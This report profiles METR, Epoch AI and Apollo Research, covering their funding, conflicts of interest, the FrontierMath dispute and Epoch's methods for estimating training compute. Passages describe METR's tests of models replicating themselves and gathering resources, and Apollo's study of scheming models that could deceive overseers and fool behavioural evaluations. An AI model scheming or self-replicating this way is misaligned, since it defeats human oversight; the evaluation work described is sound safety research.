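# Nonprofit AI safety research outside the frontier companies: METR, Epoch AI and Apollo Research

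## What are these groups, and what is "undone science"?

METR, Epoch AI and Apollo Research are small organisations that study advanced artificial intelligence from outside the companies that build it. METR tests what AI systems can do on their own, Epoch AI collects data on how fast AI is advancing, and Apollo Research looks for signs that a system would deceive the people in charge of it. All three started in 2022 or 2023, mostly on donated money. METR and Epoch AI are nonprofits. Apollo was also a nonprofit until it announced its change to a public benefit corporation (Apollo Research, 2026), which is a for-profit company whose charter also binds it to a stated public purpose.

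When these groups started, a few firms, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made all of the most capable AI models. Companies that train the most capable models of their day are called frontier companies, and the public knew mostly what they chose to publish about those models. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 together with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which contains the model's results on a range of exams originally written for humans. OpenAI chose the exams and reported the scores, but it did not disclose the model's size or how much computation it used for training. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, said that by default a few people who work closely on the technology hold most of the information about it, while everyone else, including policymakers, journalists and researchers elsewhere, gets a limited and late view.

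### The three groups

METR began as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit led by the researcher Paul Christiano. Elizabeth (Beth) Barnes ran the project, with advice from Christiano and from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Its purpose was to assess whether the newest AI systems could pose catastrophic risks to civilisation. The team declined to argue for faster or slower AI progress, but it wrote on its website that where an AI brings a significant risk of global catastrophe, the decision to build or release it "can't lie only with the company that creates it".

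An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. ARC Evals built its early ones around "autonomous replication", a model's ability to keep itself running on a cloud server, get money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. A language model alone only produces text, so the testers had to turn it into an AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. They gave it a written task, such as installing the best openly available language model on a server, and explained how it could run code and control a browser. When the model proposed a safe and legal action, the testers carried it out, returned the result and asked for the next one. If an action might do harm, they simulated the outcome. For example, they sent the model's emails to a researcher on the team, who replied according to a script.

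Even the most capable public models of the time seemed unable to complete fairly basic steps towards replication. ARC Evals was careful not to rely on this result, because it had not yet fine-tuned the models (trained them further to fix their weaknesses). It also wrote that it had not completed any evaluation it would consider authoritative.

The project already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), dated three days after GPT-4's release, discusses its evaluations of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Testing a model before its release requires non-public access, meaning access to unreleased models, internal records or staff that ordinary customers do not have.

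ARC Evals later left ARC and became an independent nonprofit called METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. METR counts 2023 as its first full year of operation. It now describes its purpose more specifically, as examining leading AI agents to find out whether the companies that develop them are heading towards a loss of control, and publishing the evidence so that the public, governments and companies can act on it. The ARC Evals page listed "finding new cybersecurity exploits and fixes" among the things that AI would probably be able to do at some point. METR has since removed the item, with a footnote explaining that AI systems can now do it.

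Sevilla founded Epoch AI in April 2022 with Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho, and it soon had a staff of thirteen, some of them part-time. *Announcing Epoch* gives its original aim as clarifying when and how "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI whose effect on society matches that of the industrial revolution. Earlier in 2022, members of the team had released a dataset of the training compute of more than 100 machine learning models. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The founders planned to use statistical trends in data like this as inputs to forecasting models, and to use those models to identify which trends deserved closer study.

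By 2025 Sevilla described the mission more broadly, as improving society's understanding of the trajectory of AI. He wrote that Epoch recommends no policies and is neutral on whether advancing AI will benefit society, a question on which its own staff disagree. That disagreement shows in what some of them did next. Besiroglu and three other employees left to start Mechanize, which creates data for automating work tasks, while Hobbhahn left to start Apollo Research.

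Apollo launched from London on 29 May 2023 with Hobbhahn as director and a starting team of eight researchers and engineers. It concentrated on a single problem, deception (Apollo Research, 2023). An AI system is "aligned" when it pursues the goals its developers intend, and a deceptive model is one that seems aligned, is not, and hides this from the people overseeing it. The current word is "scheming", which Apollo Research's *About Apollo* describes as advanced AI systems covertly pursuing misaligned objectives.

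Deception is hard to test for, because a model that is good enough at it will also pass the test. In the longer version of their announcement, Apollo Research's founders predicted that sufficiently capable models would fool every evaluation that looks only at behaviour. They therefore paired such evaluations with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model's network, and concluded that auditors would eventually need access to a model's internals, which only its developer could give them.

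The same announcement compares Apollo with ARC Evals, which was testing a wide range of capabilities, while Apollo would go "narrow and deep" on deception and its prerequisites. Its founders added that they would have wanted a second team even if it did the same work, since two teams would reach their judgements somewhat independently. They hoped to serve the companies as an external auditor. They also had a political aim. In 2023, they believed, safety researchers had to show that a model was dangerous. Demonstrating dangerous capabilities in controlled settings might shift the burden of proof to the companies, which would then have to show why their models were not dangerous, much as makers of medicines and aircraft do.

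Other groups do related work, including Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Sevilla mentions two others, the AI Index and the company Artificial Analysis, as partly similar to Epoch.

### Undone science

Sociologists were calling gaps like the ones these founders described "undone science" well before anyone founded an AI evaluation group. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2009) applies the term to areas of research "left unfunded, incomplete, or generally ignored" that social movements or civil society organisations often identify as worthy of more work. Whether research counts as undone therefore depends on point of view, since an industry or a research community may think a question is not worth asking even when a campaign group regards it as a gap.

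One of their four cases, from co-author Gwen Ottinger's fieldwork, concerns people who live beside refineries and chemical plants in the United States and suspect that the emissions make them ill. For a broad picture of air quality, regulators took twenty-four-hour samples every sixth day, and Louisiana's legal limits are averages over eight hours or a year. Short bursts of pollution from accidents or gas flaring don't show up in averages like these. In 1994 a Californian engineering firm designed a cheap sampler, known as a bucket, that catches air over a few minutes, and an Oakland nonprofit, Communities for a Better Environment, adapted it so that residents could take samples themselves.

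Activists had their bucket samples analysed with the same laboratory method that regulators used, so experts gave their figures some credence. In Norco, Louisiana, residents documented very high concentrations of toxic compounds, and in 2002 Shell began an extensive monitoring programme there. But when activists compared samples taken over a few minutes with legal limits set as long-term averages, state officials rejected the comparison. Shell's programme also measured long-term averages, so it did not capture the short bursts of pollution that had worried the residents. Frickel and colleagues conclude that accepted standards help outsiders get their data considered but also give experts a ready reason to dismiss it.

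Frickel and colleagues think such gaps arise systematically. They argue that because elites set the agendas of public and private funders, and research has become complex and expensive, the knowledge produced tends to follow the assumptions and material interests of privileged groups. David Hess, one of Frickel's co-authors, emphasizes funding in *Mobilized Publics, Science, and Technology*, a summary of his own work. He describes undone science as the systematic underfunding of areas that could bring significant public benefit.

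The 2009 article calls this "only a tendency". Funders differ, elites disagree among themselves, scientists keep some autonomy, and some projects are cheap enough to do without a grant. The evidence is also modest. It comes mostly from interviews and participant observation, three of the four cases concern health and the environment, and the article leaves open whether the pattern holds in other fields. Applying it to AI is therefore a hypothesis, with the obvious difficulty that the groups that noticed these gaps found wealthy donors rather quickly.

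The remaining case shows that civil society can also discourage research. Joanna Kempner and her colleagues interviewed forty-one researchers about work they had avoided as too contentious. Some who experimented on animals said that fear of activists had changed what they studied, and one would not work with primates for that reason.

AI evaluation has its own version of this problem, in which the people who want the research also worry about doing it. Apollo's founders thought it plausible that a group testing for dangerous capabilities might create a dangerous model by accident, or publish a blueprint for one. They answered that the models of 2023 were too weak to do the serious harm they had in mind, though they expected this to change, and that a tester could look for the components of deception separately. They compared this to pointing out that somebody has enough uranium for a bomb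 but cannot build one. They also planned to control which research they published.

### Three ways to leave a question alone

The word "undone" covers situations that call for quite different remedies.

Sometimes nobody studies a question, often because the answer would earn no money or would cost too much to find. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*, an article on civil society's part in technology assessment, gives the example of rare diseases, which medical and pharmaceutical research neglected for a long time, until patient associations won them attention. Sevilla recalls a similar gap in AI, where little public analysis of trends existed when Epoch started. Filling such gaps takes people, time and money, but doesn't require any company's agreement.

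In other cases a company has studied the question but does not publish the answer. OpenAI, for example, knows how much computation went into GPT-4. Strictly speaking, this is not undone science, because the knowledge exists but is hidden from the public. Frickel and colleagues touch on this when they cite historical work on how trade secrets and classified research make knowledge invisible. Paying someone to find the number again is a poor substitute for publication, but unless a law requires disclosure or the company changes its mind, outsiders can only estimate it from public information. A harder problem is that outsiders often cannot tell whether unpublished research was done at all. A company that has published no test of whether its model deceives people may have run one and kept the result private, or may never have run one.

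On other questions, only the company concerned publishes research, so the public has an answer, perhaps a very detailed one, from a single source with a stake in it. In discussing undone science, a *Symposium* on risk and ignorance in reproductive biomedicine notes that a lack of research into a product's risks often coincides with much more industry-funded research supporting its safety and efficacy. This matters even if nobody is dishonest. Shell's instruments in Norco may have been perfectly accurate, but they measured averages, and the residents had asked about peaks. An AI company similarly chooses the tasks, conditions and timing of its tests, and which results to publish.

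To check a company's claim about its own model, a second team needs access to the same model, and if the claim bears on whether to release the model, the team needs that access before the release. Only the company can grant it. Apollo's founders wrote in 2023 that they could advance interpretability and evaluation methods even if no company ever let them audit a state-of-the-art model, but that all their goals as auditors depended on some company doing so.

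## Who pays for the work, and what do the groups take from the companies?

METR takes no payment from AI companies. Epoch AI is funded mostly by grants but also sells services to AI companies, and Apollo Research charges them for evaluations. A group that checks a company's claims about its models loses most of its usefulness if readers suspect that the company paid for the answer. Refusing company money is the simplest way to prevent this, but evaluations are expensive, and the groups also need things that donors can't supply, such as access to unreleased models.

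### METR: donations and free tokens

METR's first large grant came in October 2024 from the Audacious Project, a funding collective that is based at the nonprofit TED and includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, the collective raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR. RAND's part of the project is mainly to study whether people could misuse AI systems, and METR's is to study what the systems can do as autonomous agents.

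The sums have grown quickly since. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. Its *Updates* entry for 14 August 2026 reports new commitments of around $71 million over six months, more than four times METR's share of the Audacious money.

METR names many of its donors, among them Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Some of its money comes from public bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models, is on the donor list, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical help in assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. METR describes that contract as a small part of its income. The donor list gives no amounts, so an outsider cannot tell which donor METR depends on most. METR sorts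 sensitive information into six confidentiality levels, and its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes funding among the things the policy covers.

METR has strict rules on company money. It accepts no compensation for its risk assessments (*Featured Research*) and no gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees" (*Why donate?*). The ban on employees' gifts is fairly new. In a fundraising appeal that seems to date from 2025, METR was still open to them, provided the givers were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. That limit was generous, since METR could have drawn 40% of its budget from OpenAI and Anthropic staff without breaking its own rule. It would then have struggled to persuade people that it was independent of either company.

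In the same appeal, METR admits that it is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gives free use of the companies' models as an example. Companies charge for their models by the token, a chunk of text about as long as a short word, and an agent that works on a task for hours uses a great many. METR gets free tokens from companies whose models it evaluates, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It calls the quantity "significant" but does not give its value. METR also uses the tokens for research and engineering, and by 2025 several companies were giving it free access for research even when it was not evaluating anything of theirs. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* includes an earlier METR statement that companies had provided compute credits.

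The companies have more leverage over METR through access to unreleased models than through free tokens. If one of them cut off the tokens, METR could probably buy its own with part of the $71 million and do somewhat less research, but it could not buy access to a model that is not on sale. METR lists 22 risk assessments from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 19 of them as partnerships with a company. The other three concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose developers let anyone download and run them. A company that disliked METR's findings could therefore decline the next evaluation and would not need to threaten METR's budget.

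Refusing company money also makes it harder for METR to recruit. It needs people who can follow the companies' increasingly complicated arguments about safety. Those people might otherwise work for the companies, so METR has to compete with what the companies pay. In the 2025 appeal, METR wrote that fundraising was limiting its recruiting to some degree. More recently, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the group was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

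### Epoch AI: one large donor and many clients

Epoch is much more open about amounts. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, nearly all with a date and a sum. The stated sums add up to about $50.1 million since June 2022. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave $47.8 million of that, or roughly 96%. Almost half of its support came in a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026, and it gave another $8.5 million in April 2025. The next largest donors are the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with $646,000, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, with $600,000.

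Epoch's main donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is less neutral about AI than Epoch is. *Epoch — General Support (2022)*, the record of its first grant of $1.96 million, lists the money under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". That doesn't show that the donor influences Epoch's findings. Some of Epoch's work would be an odd choice for a funder worried about AI, and Epoch concedes that many of its projects may help to advance the technology. But if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it, Epoch would have little income apart from what its clients pay.

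Epoch AI's many clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the UK government, the EU AI Office, the Electric Power Research Institute and two investment firms, Bridgewater and Sequoia Capital Global Equities. Anthropic paid for a small pilot in 2024, and METR has been a client for a software engineering benchmark. Epoch gives the year and subject of this work but no prices, and it may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. Readers can therefore calculate how much Epoch depends on Coefficient Giving but not how much it depends on OpenAI. The OpenAI figure would be more interesting because Epoch publishes scores for OpenAI's models.

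Epoch tries to charge at least what industry consultants would, so that donations do not subsidise its clients, and it spends the profits on its public research. Before it takes on a partner, it considers whether it will be able to publish the work and whether it will keep full editorial independence. Neither is a strict requirement, and Epoch makes exceptions, for instance when it advises governments on sensitive topics.

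Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that if AI takes off, the gains would let it do more work when that work matters most. This makes sense as a hedge, but it also means that Epoch benefits financially when the market is optimistic about AI, while it publishes research on how long AI progress can continue and sells advice to investors. The effect on its research is probably small, but Epoch does not disclose which stocks it owns, so outsiders can't tell whether it holds shares in Alphabet, the parent company of its client Google DeepMind.

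### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch's paid work once caused it serious trouble over FrontierMath, its best-known benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing AI models, and this one consists of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch collected from mathematicians. Epoch wanted to find out whether AI could solve novel problems that require hard reasoning. The problems have to stay private, because a model trained on a problem and its solution may just be reproducing the solution.

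Writing hundreds of such problems is expensive. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it approached several potential funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for a pilot. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems that form the core of the benchmark, and it received both the statements and the solutions. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

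Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. Their agreement required OpenAI's permission to disclose its role. Epoch had asked for permission but received it only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark. Epoch then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but still did not disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and had the solutions.

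The complaints came in January 2025. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum called bruce compiled the claims and replies, warning that this was a quick summary with almost no additional fact-checking. The original complaint alleged that the mathematicians had not known who was paying, and that no agreement seemed to stop OpenAI from training its models on the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions but had verbally agreed not to train on them. He added that Epoch could check the scores independently with a "holdout" set of problems that OpenAI had not seen. The project's lead, Elliot Glazer, then pointed out that the holdout set did not exist yet. He believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout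 problems.

An OpenAI employee denied any misuse, saying the company downloaded FrontierMath long after it had fixed the training data and looked at o3's results only after it had chosen the final version of the model. The second point matters because a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it, for example by building several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best.

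The mathematicians' complaint was partly about consent, since some might not have wanted to write test problems for an AI company. Epoch's position on this was weak, because its agreement with OpenAI did not prevent it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. In January, Epoch acknowledged that many contributors had not known the details. In June, its director, Jaime Sevilla, said it had been a mistake to tell only those who explicitly asked.

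It is less clear whether the scores were wrong. Nothing that Epoch, OpenAI or the forum critics published shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, and the employee's denial is detailed. But when OpenAI announced the score, the only protections were a verbal agreement and the company's own account of what it had done. An independent benchmark is supposed to remove the need to trust the company. Sevilla conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models".

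Epoch's technical remedy was a holdout set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. This is an improvement because solutions stored on a company's servers can get into training data by accident. OpenAI could still get the solutions by deliberately hiring mathematicians to solve the problems. The set is also so small that each problem is worth two percentage points of the score, and OpenAI owns these problems too.

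In January 2025 Epoch also promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose sponsors publicly without being asked. In June it promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them, either by publishing them or by offering access to any company for a fee. These promises did not undo its existing contract with OpenAI. By then OpenAI had commissioned a harder set, Tier 4, and was still the only AI company with access to FrontierMath. Epoch has continued to work with OpenAI, and the company's 2026 entries in Epoch's list include an audit of FrontierMath's data.

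### Apollo Research: should evaluators be paid?

Apollo thinks companies should pay for evaluations. In Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it explains that it generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value, and that it wants AI evaluation to model itself on larger, established industries. Financial auditing is the obvious comparison, since there the audited company pays the auditor. Apollo has four rules to limit the damage:

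- It accepts no work where the payment depends on the outcome.
- It takes no separate grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Staff with a financial interest in an organisation stay out of its evaluation.
- It accepts no work that would misrepresent its research or results.

There is a decent case for charging companies for evaluations. Otherwise donors cover a cost that rich companies could easily bear, and the number of evaluators can't grow faster than donations. But an evaluator that charges wants to be hired again, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. A rule against payment by result doesn't remove this incentive, because a fixed fee for one evaluation doesn't guarantee another. METR has a similar incentive, since it wants to be invited back, but Apollo would lose income as well as access.

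Apollo has also received industry money through a grant from the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that frontier companies set up, lists Apollo in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* as one of eleven recipients of more than $5 million in total. Apollo's grant is for work on monitors that try to detect scheming in AI agents. The grant looks awkward given Apollo's second rule, though the Forum is separate from its member companies, and a shared fund gives any single company less influence than a direct gift would.

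Until January 2026 Apollo worked under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations on a project's behalf. When it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, it said demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and a nonprofit would struggle to meet it at scale. It also expects AI safety to become a large market and intends to shape it. Apollo had discussed the possibility of the change publicly in 2023 and says it also discussed it with the foundations that supported it. The venture capital firm 50Y led the first round of investment, and the other investors include Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo did not disclose the amount. Philanthropy still pays for part of its governance work and some of its research.

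Donors had paid for the research that the new company wanted to use, so Apollo hired an outside firm to value the nonprofit's intellectual property, and the company bought it at that price. The nonprofit keeps the money and is to spend its remaining funds on its original mission, for example by supporting other people's work on evaluations. Apollo had not settled the details in January 2026. It did not publish the price, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company's investors got the donor-funded research for less than it was worth.

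To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board as "mission seats". The directors who hold them must be independent of the company and its funders, and they may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress. The board had three seats at the time, and if it grows to six, there will be two mission directors. Mission directors would hold a third of the votes on either board, so the other directors could outvote them, and Apollo mentioned no veto in its announcement. A mission director may be more useful as someone who would learn early that the company was drifting from its purpose and could resign in public.

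The conversion also brought a new conflict. Apollo now has a product arm that is building tools to monitor and control AI coding agents, and it is looking for its first customers among companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents. A monitoring business sells more when customers believe that AI agents need watching, so a finding that models scheme helps its sales. Meanwhile, the evaluation contracts give Apollo a reason to be gentle with the same companies. These incentives push in opposite directions but probably don't cancel out. Apollo's response is to keep the product arm separate and continue expanding its research.

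### Ties that payment rules do not reach

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that frontier companies admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee, and he named METR as an example. Critics then looked harder at METR's own connections. Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, claimed in a widely read post that METR ultimately depends on the value of Anthropic. He argued that the Anthropic shares of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund Coefficient Giving and the foundation Good Ventures, which in turn support METR.

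Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it, though the shares do exist. According to Protos, Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in early 2025, and later estimated it at up to 0.8% of the company, which could be worth more than $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring them no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares had not gone to his organisation.

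METR's published list of donors names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others", so either could still be a donor. The argument that a funder's interest in Anthropic could distort research findings, if it is sound, applies more plainly to Epoch, which openly gets most of its donations from Coefficient Giving. But for that to happen, the people who control the foundation would have to care more about the price of Anthropic's shares than about the risks they give money to reduce, and the researchers would have to know this and act on it.

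Personal ties are a more direct worry, and METR has disclosed some of its own. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes a METR report acknowledging that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff of the companies. Gyges credits METR for its candour but argues that the disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks that by this standard METR would probably have to recuse itself from evaluating Anthropic.

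Personal and financial ties to the companies are hard to avoid in a field this small. Karnofsky, METR's early adviser and a co-founder of what is now Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and a co-founder of Anthropic. Barnes used to work at OpenAI and held shares in it. OpenAI did not allow her to donate the shares or give them to another employee, so in September 2021 she signed a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of the proceeds. She has since sold them, and writes that she would have done so earlier if OpenAI had offered more opportunities to sell. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in the assessments they affect.

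## How does Epoch AI estimate what companies do not publish?

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training compute, size or hardware. Outsiders care about training compute because models trained with more of it have generally performed better, so Epoch AI tries to estimate it when developers don't publish it. Its database now has more than 3,700 entries. For some, the developer published the compute figure, while for others Epoch's estimate is little more than an informed guess.

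Epoch measures training compute in floating point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Epoch's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts the compute used to train a model's final version and any earlier model it builds on. The count leaves out versions that researchers trained and discarded, partly because developers seldom report them.

### Counting operations, or counting chips

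If a developer publishes the design of a model and the amount of training text, anyone can calculate the compute. A language model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts. For each token of text, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as many operations. Together that makes 6 FLOP for each parameter and token:

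training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active parameters. A developer that does not publish a model's size usually does not publish the number of active parameters either.

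The other method needs no information about the model itself, only about the machines:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of theoretical peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. For GPT-4, commonly used inputs give about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Epoch lists and is nearly 70 times GPT-3's total.

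| Input for GPT-4 | Value | Where it comes from | Result with a different value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 25,000 Nvidia A100s | Secondhand reports | 1.7 × 10^25 with 20,000 chips |
| Training time | 95 days | Secondhand reports | 2.0 × 10^25 with 90 days, 2.2 × 10^25 with 100 |
| Peak speed | 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second | Nvidia's data sheet | Little doubt, if the reports name the right chip |
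| Utilisation | 33% | Comparison with other large runs | 3.2 × 10^25 with 50% |

Utilisation looks like the weakest input, but values from other training runs limit how far off an estimate can be. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, large runs typically reach 30–50%. Reported values include 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. The evidence is thin because Epoch AI has utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

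Because the formula multiplies its inputs, a chip count that is 20% too high makes the result 20% too high, and several errors in the same direction compound. GPT-4's total falls to 1.5 × 10^25 with 20,000 chips, 90 days and 30% utilisation, and rises to 4.0 × 10^25 with 30,000 chips, 100 days and 50% utilisation. Even under these fairly pessimistic assumptions, the two results are less than a factor of three apart.

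A bigger danger is that the secondhand reports are wrong. Epoch grades its confidence in each estimate, and each grade is meant as a 90% interval. A "Confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" one within 10 and a "Speculative" one within 31. Its documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" estimate. Taken literally, that means the true value could be anywhere from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26, which is too wide to be much use. That seems overcautious if the reports are broadly right, but an outsider can't rule out that they are wrong.

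Epoch checks the methods against each other when it has enough information to use both. For the few models where it did, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7, which suggests that the arithmetic is sound. But the comparison is only possible when a developer is unusually open, so it is only weak evidence that the estimates for secretive developers are accurate.

Developers' statements sometimes provide an unintended check on Epoch AI's estimates. Inflection, an AI start-up, said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute used for GPT-4. Based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, Inflection-2.5 would have used 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the 1.0 × 10^25 that Inflection had reported for its previous, weaker model. Epoch assumed that the newer model had used at least as much compute as the older one and recorded 1.0 × 10^25 for it. If both that assumption and Inflection's percentage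 are right, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth more than Epoch's estimate and well within its margin of error.

### When the hardware is secret too

When outsiders know neither a model's design nor its hardware, Epoch estimates its training compute from its benchmark scores. For other models with known training compute, it plots compute against scores on a benchmark and fits an S-shaped curve. The curve shows roughly how much compute a model would need to reach the first model's score. Epoch repeats this for every benchmark it has and takes the median estimate.

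Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, by treating that compute as unknown and estimating it from the other models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the largest version of Meta's Llama 3, the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was 3.8 × 10^25. For DeepSeek-v2, a Chinese model, it gave 4.6 times the true figure.

The method tends to overestimate newer models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same score with less compute. Epoch partly corrects for this by fitting its curves only to relatively efficient models. It decided not to use the method for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, because the model came out later than the others and the estimate would probably have been too high. Epoch also tells users not to include these estimates in studies of how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates are themselves based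 on those scores.

Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, cause a more serious problem. They work through a question at length before answering, which uses a lot of compute, so a high score may not reflect a large training run. Epoch does not apply the method to them.

Epoch can also estimate training compute from a company's remarks about cost. Anthropic suggested that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch inferred a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, with a best estimate of 3.4 × 10^25. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, published an article on the model. Anthropic then corrected him, saying that it would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and repeating the remark about cost, according to a note by Mollick that the blogger Simon Willison quotes.

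Anthropic was correcting Mollick, not Epoch, whose range is consistent with what the company said. If any company has publicly disputed one of Epoch's own compute figures, the dispute has attracted little attention. The lack of prominent disputes does not confirm the figures, because a company has no duty to correct a wrong estimate and may prefer its competitors to believe it.

By mid-2025, Epoch had identified 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in European AI law. It could not estimate the compute of eight of them, all from OpenAI or Google, including the reasoning models o1 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the video generators Sora and Veo. Epoch included them because they performed well and their developers had enough hardware. Of the 25 figures it gave, only Inflection-2's came directly from the developer's announcement. Another 22 models might have belonged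 on the list, but Epoch could not tell. In *Please Report Your Compute*, a summary of an article for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Epoch asks researchers to report their compute routinely. The list suggests that the request has had little effect on the companies that use the most compute.

### How fast is training compute growing?

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) used a dataset of 123 milestone systems that Epoch's founders released early that year. It found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, which is fourfold growth per year. The best-known earlier estimate, which OpenAI made in 2018 with about a tenth as much data, was a doubling every 3.4 months, or more than elevenfold growth per year. The paper concludes that many forecasts based on OpenAI's figure had been biased towards rapid progress.

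The three eras in the title are the period before deep learning, the deep learning era and a large-scale era that began in the mid-2010s, when companies started to train unusually large models. Epoch called this division one of the more speculative parts of the paper, and the division matters less now than the doubling time.

The current estimate of growth is slightly higher. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. This doesn't necessarily mean that growth has sped up since the 2022 paper, which covered milestone systems of all kinds over a longer period. Companies achieved this growth by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. The cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year,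 more slowly than compute, because better chips provide more compute per dollar.

Epoch knows less about 2026 than a trend line drawn through that year suggests. In its 2026 data, the largest known training run still used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, somebody would have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company did this and kept it private or whether growth slowed.

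Some evidence suggests that growth in training compute paused. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, although GPT-5 came later and was the more important product. Epoch thinks OpenAI had found that it could improve a smaller model more cheaply with additional training afterwards, and that market pressure left little time to do this at a larger scale. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Testing that forecast requires a reliable compute figure for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

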